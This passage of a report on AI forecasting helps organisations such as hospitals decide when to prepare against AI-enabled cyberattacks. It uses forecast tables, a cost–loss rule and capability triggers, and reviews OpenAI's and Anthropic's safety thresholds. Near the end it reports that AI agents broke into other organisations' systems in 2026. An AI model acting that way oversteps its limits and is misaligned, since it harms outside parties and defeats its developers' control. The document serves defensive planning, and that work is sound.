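| AI Digest survey | 62% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | $16 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $30.4 billion |
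| AI Digest survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 h 6 min by May |
| Metaculus | first "weakly general" AI in January 2026 | question still open in July 2026 |

The Cybench miss matters most to defenders, because even people who expected fast progress underestimated how quickly AI would learn to attack computers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines written explanations from a few dozen forecasters for the cause. Some had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of closer scrutiny.

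The experts on the standing panel have also been too cautious. They expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and to reach 33% only by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five when the experts had expected about two.

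The experts' forecast for METR's time horizons also looks slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes (Naam's four hours was a less exact reading from METR's chart). Reaching eight hours would take another 1.4 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months and ten months if it doubles every seven. Either way, that would be around three years earlier than the median expert expects.

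Forecasts have also overestimated the speed of progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. At that pace, a change forecast for a year ahead would take about 18 months. By August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

On Metaculus, the expected date of the first weakly general AI, meaning a single system that passes a fixed list of tests, has kept moving. The Decoder once reported a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of October 2026 in the winter of 2024–25. The Metaculus date was April 2027 the following August and September 2027 or later by July 2026, a slip of at least 11 months in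 about a year and a half. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, an older review of 259 questions, found weak evidence that the site's users tended to expect too much progress.

Individual forecasters can change their minds faster than an organisation can finish a project. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved one of his main forecasts from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The forecast is for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. During 2025, his group had moved its dates further into the future. A hospital that based a two-year project on one of these dates could see the date change several times before the project was finished.

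The project's current dates also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Allowing for a slowdown would make the dates later, so a planner who reads them as plain predictions will expect the threat too soon.

The 2022 tournament offers some guidance on which forecasts to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that individual participants did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. The rule had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Participants were too optimistic about clean-energy technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32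 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

A planner who needs a number for the next year or two can therefore start from the measured trend and check it against the median forecast of a large group. Trusting the best short-term forecaster about the more distant future is less promising, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions in the tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

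### The cost–loss rule

Suppose a hospital can spend $1 million on a security system that would prevent a $20 million loss. The system takes two years to build, and the board will reconsider the decision in a year. If the board waits until then to start, the system will be ready in three years at the earliest instead of two. The two choices differ only in the third year, so the board needs to estimate the probability p of a damaging attack in that year.

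Starting now saves p × L on average, where L is the loss the system would prevent, and costs C. It is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

Here C / L is 1/20, so the hospital should start now if the probability is above 5%. At 10%, the system costs $1 million and saves an average of $2 million. At 2%, it saves an average of only $400,000.

C is the extra cost of starting now, which may be less than the price of the system. If the hospital will buy the system next year anyway, starting now only means paying a year early. That might cost $50,000 in interest, which would lower the threshold to 0.25%. C is the full $1 million only if another year of evidence could show that the hospital doesn't need the system.

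The rule is easy to apply when everyone agrees that p is well above or well below 5%, but often they don't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Disagreement between forecasters can change the decision. In the olympiad forecasts, with a threshold of 5%, the superforecasters' 2.3% would have meant waiting and the experts' 8.6% would have meant preparing.

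Suppose three advisers give the hospital probabilities of 1%, 4% and 20%. The median, 4%, is below the threshold, but the average, 8.3%, is above it. If the board finds all three equally credible, the average is the right figure for this decision, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability and the median does not depend on how high the highest forecast is.

The board may well trust the third adviser less. The combined probability passes 5% once his weight reaches one in seven, if the other two advisers share the rest equally. The board can then discuss whether he deserves that much weight, which is easier than agreeing on the exact chance of an attack in three years' time.

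The calculation also assumed that the system stops every attack it is meant to stop. If it stops only a share e of them, the threshold becomes C / (e × L). If e is 50%, the threshold doubles to 10%.

For a defence against AI agents, e depends on how fast the agents improve. The share of attackers kept out in the table comes from the earlier example of a monitoring system that takes 24 months to install. The table also uses an assumed cost of $1 million for the system and an assumed loss of $20 million.

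| Doubling time | Model of failure | Attackers kept out | Probability needed to justify the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's curve | 70% | 7% |
| 7 months | Half-life | 14% | 36% |
| 4 months | METR's curve | 44% | 11% |
| 4 months | Half-life | 2% | impossible (over 100%) |

Faster progress makes an attack more likely, but it also makes a defence that depends on attackers making mistakes less useful. A forecast of faster progress can therefore be a reason not to buy such a defence and to look for one that works even when attackers make few mistakes.

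### Should the money go to today's problems?

Many organisations still fail at basic security, and money spent defending against the agents of 2029 can't be spent on fixing this. The cost–loss rule doesn't account for that trade-off, because it tests whether a defence is worth its cost, not whether it is the best use of the money. Suppose the hospital has $1 million to spend on one of two defences. Replacing its staff's reused passwords with physical login keys would remove a 30% chance of losing $5 million, saving $1.5 million on average. A system against future agents with a 6% chance of preventing a $20 million loss would save $1.2 million on average. Both defences are worth their cost, but the keys would save $300,000 more on average.

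The objection is right about this hospital, and probably about most organisations with obvious gaps. But some spending on future defences is still justified, because the parts that take longest to arrange are sometimes cheap. If the hospital is replacing its servers anyway, choosing ones that staff can patch without a restart might add $100,000 to the price. It could pay for that now, issue the keys to most of its staff and leave the rest of the future system until next year.

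Organisations also show little sign of habitually overspending on distant threats. Generous and colleagues describe a "deep reluctance" in national security to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never materialise. They want such spending to increase, so their account isn't neutral, but it fits any organisation that raises its security spending only after an attack.

### Will planners prepare for the wrong threat?

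A defence can be ready on time and still be useless if the attack takes another form. The survey of 421 people shows how this might happen, because respondents predicted benchmark scores well but consequences less well. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high in 2025, which it did. According to Epoch AI, many of them doubted that AI could give much practical help to people without expertise. A planner who had used their forecasts to divide a budget between cyber and biological threats would probably have given too little to biological threats.

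Generous and colleagues respond by planning for classes of threat, because it is often easier to give useful warning of a class than to work out exactly how an adversary would build a particular weapon. A hospital can likewise plan for attackers to make many more attempts at very low cost, even though it can't know which program an agent will exploit in 2029. Limiting login attempts and separating departments' networks reduce the damage from most attacks of that kind.

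A class can also be too broad to be useful. "AI-enabled attack" covers both a forged invoice and sabotage of a ward's equipment, and no single purchase protects against both. The class should be narrow enough that the planner can name a defence that works against most of it, and test whether that defence works.

### Do the people raising the alarm profit from it?

Security companies sell more when customers are worried, and AI companies attract investment by describing their products as immensely powerful. Some of their predictions have been badly wrong. For example, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* grades this prediction as mostly false.

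Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The planner therefore has reason to give those warnings less weight. But the most sceptical forecast isn't necessarily the best. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had no commercial interest in the answer, and they underestimated AI progress more than the subject experts did.

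Companies also have reasons to play down danger. A developer that calls its model dangerous invites regulation and may have to restrict sales. The forecasters who expected companies to hide high Cybench scores understood this incentive but overestimated its effect. A warning is more credible when the company gives something up by issuing it, such as a feature that customers would pay for. It is most credible when an outside tester with no product to sell reaches the same result.

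### Is resilience better than prediction?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. Resilience is the ability to absorb and recover from a shock, whatever its cause. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, and they worry that drastic measures against a feared superintelligence would do harm if it never arrived.

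Their advice fits the forecasting record well. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers doesn't need to predict when agents will be able to run a whole hacking campaign. The same preparation also helps in a flood or a power cut.

But resilience also takes time to build. Planners have to decide how many days of disruption to prepare for, buy spare equipment and train staff, all of which depends on how bad they expect attacks to be. Resilience also does little for stolen secrets, including an AI company's model weights. Planners still need to estimate when threats of irreversible loss will arrive, so the argument for resilience is strongest for services that can be restored.

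### Measures worth having at any level of capability

The cost–loss rule shows exactly when a planner can ignore the forecast. Let B be the amount a defence saves by stopping attacks that already happen. Starting now is then worthwhile if

p > (C − B) / L

If B is at least as large as C, the right-hand side is zero or less, and the defence is worth its cost even if agents never improve. Keeping backups that an intruder can't delete and closing the accounts of people who have left are both likely to meet this condition in most hospitals.

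Even benefits that cover only part of a defence's cost can lower the threshold considerably. If the hospital's $1 million system would save $800,000 by stopping ordinary criminals, the threshold falls from 5% to 1%. All three advisers gave at least 1%, so they no longer have to agree on a number. When forecasts vary widely, looking for a defence with a larger B will often help a planner more than looking for a better forecaster.

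Some defences have almost no benefit today. Few current attackers could steal model weights from a building designed to resist a thousand expert hackers, so much of the extra protection helps only against future or very capable opponents. The planner needs another method for such defences.

### Triggers and safety margins

A planner can commit in advance to act when agents reach a stated level of capability. She then doesn't have to predict when that will happen, but she does have to set the trigger low enough. To be ready for a dangerous horizon H, she has to divide it by the growth expected during the T months of building, if horizons double every D months. She therefore has to start when agents reach

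H / 2^(T/D)

The table uses a horizon of one working month, or 192 hours, as the danger level.

| Time needed to build the defence | Trigger if horizons double every 7 months | Trigger if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 174 hours | 161 hours |
| 6 months | 106 hours | 68 hours |
| 12 months | 59 hours | 24 hours |
| 24 months | 18 hours | 3 hours |

For a 24-month project, the trigger at the faster pace is three hours, and GPT-5 passed that in August 2025. At the slower pace it is 18 hours, close to the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. An organisation that considers 192 hours dangerous and needs two years to respond should probably have started already.

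The quicker defences have a different problem, because their triggers are all above 16 hours, the limit beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. A hospital that planned to act when agents reached 59 hours might never get a reliable measurement showing that they had. It would have to choose a trigger that existing tests can measure, even if that meant acting earlier than the formula requires, or wait for a harder test and accept the risk in the meantime.

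Models also improve between tests. If a testing body examines new models every six months, an agent may pass the trigger just after one test and nobody will know until the next, so the planner should add six months to the building time. A defence that takes six months to build then needs the trigger for a 12-month lead time, which at the faster pace is 24 hours instead of 68. The planner should also allow for the time it takes to publish the results, and add some extra for attackers who build a better scaffold than the testers did.

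A margin in months works only if capability grows fairly smoothly. A trigger set at "30% success on Zero Energy" would have given no warning, because success on that AISI range jumped from zero to 100% in one generation of models. Planners should therefore base triggers on a series of increasingly difficult tests, so that an agent passes several easier tests before it reaches the level they fear.

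The planner should also get the money approved in advance, because any delay after the trigger counts as building time.

### OpenAI's ratings in 2026

AI developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. The system card, a report published with the model, describes this as a precaution, since OpenAI had no definite proof that the model was that capable.

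Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI had said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model at that level, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began the general release with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

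Acting before there is proof makes sense under the cost–loss rule. Restricting a harmless model loses some sales and annoys some customers, while releasing a dangerous one could do far more harm, so even a modest probability of danger justifies the restriction. The approach also works when tests become too easy. If a model passes every available test, its developer cannot tell how capable it is, and so acts cautiously because it cannot rule out dangerous capabilities.

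The weakness is that a developer may soon be unable to rule out the danger for any new model. If every release is rated High or Critical, the rating no longer helps outsiders decide which models to worry about, and the developer comes under pressure to loosen the definition.

The warnings came early enough for some purposes but not others. OpenAI had 25 days between its August statement and the Critical rating, which was enough time to restrict access because a developer can do that in its own software. The August statement came too late to prevent the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened when OpenAI had no model at the Critical level.

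Physical security is much further behind. A company that began preparing for Security Level 5 on the day of the Critical rating, and took the 33 months allowed in the task force's plan, would finish in June 2029. In *AI 2027*, the leading developer reaches Level 3, which protects against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that level, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents, though it says the protection of model weights alone may be better. By the project's own grading, capability has come closer to the scenario's schedule than security has.

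Outside defenders also had little time, because the cybersecurity rating went from High to Critical in about seven months. Restricting Astra gives defenders some more time, until other developers build something similar without restrictions. The AI Futures Project cites an estimate that the best Chinese models are about four months behind the best American ones, and thinks the true gap may be longer. If a four-month gap holds for cyber skills, a hospital would have time to install overdue patches but not to finish a two-year project, even if it had started the project on the day of the High rating.

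### Can outsiders rely on a developer's commitments?

A developer's capability threshold helps other organisations only if the developer keeps to it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

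The change is defensible, because if one developer stops while the others continue, the dangerous capability arrives at about the same time and the developer that cared most about safety has less influence over it. But a pledge with this exception gives the least protection when competition is closest. The AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that the leading American companies were at most two months apart. If they stay that close, the exception will apply most of the time.

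OpenAI has changed its thresholds too. The 2025 survey asked whether the company would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework that April, as Epoch AI notes, so nobody could score the answers. An organisation that had planned to act when the rating rose would have been waiting for a change that was no longer possible.

A company that drops a pledge may still pause training. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026, but only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so the pauses gave outsiders no advance warning.

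Outsiders can still learn from a developer's ratings, since a company that calls its own model dangerous probably has evidence for it, but the absence of a rating shouldn't reassure them. A hospital would be safer setting its own triggers for action, based on results that independent testers publish. Its board could decide that once a freely downloadable model completes a simulated attack like The Last Ones, staff must install urgent patches within two days instead of a month. If the board approves the overtime budget at the same meeting, it won't need to debate forecasts when the result comes out.
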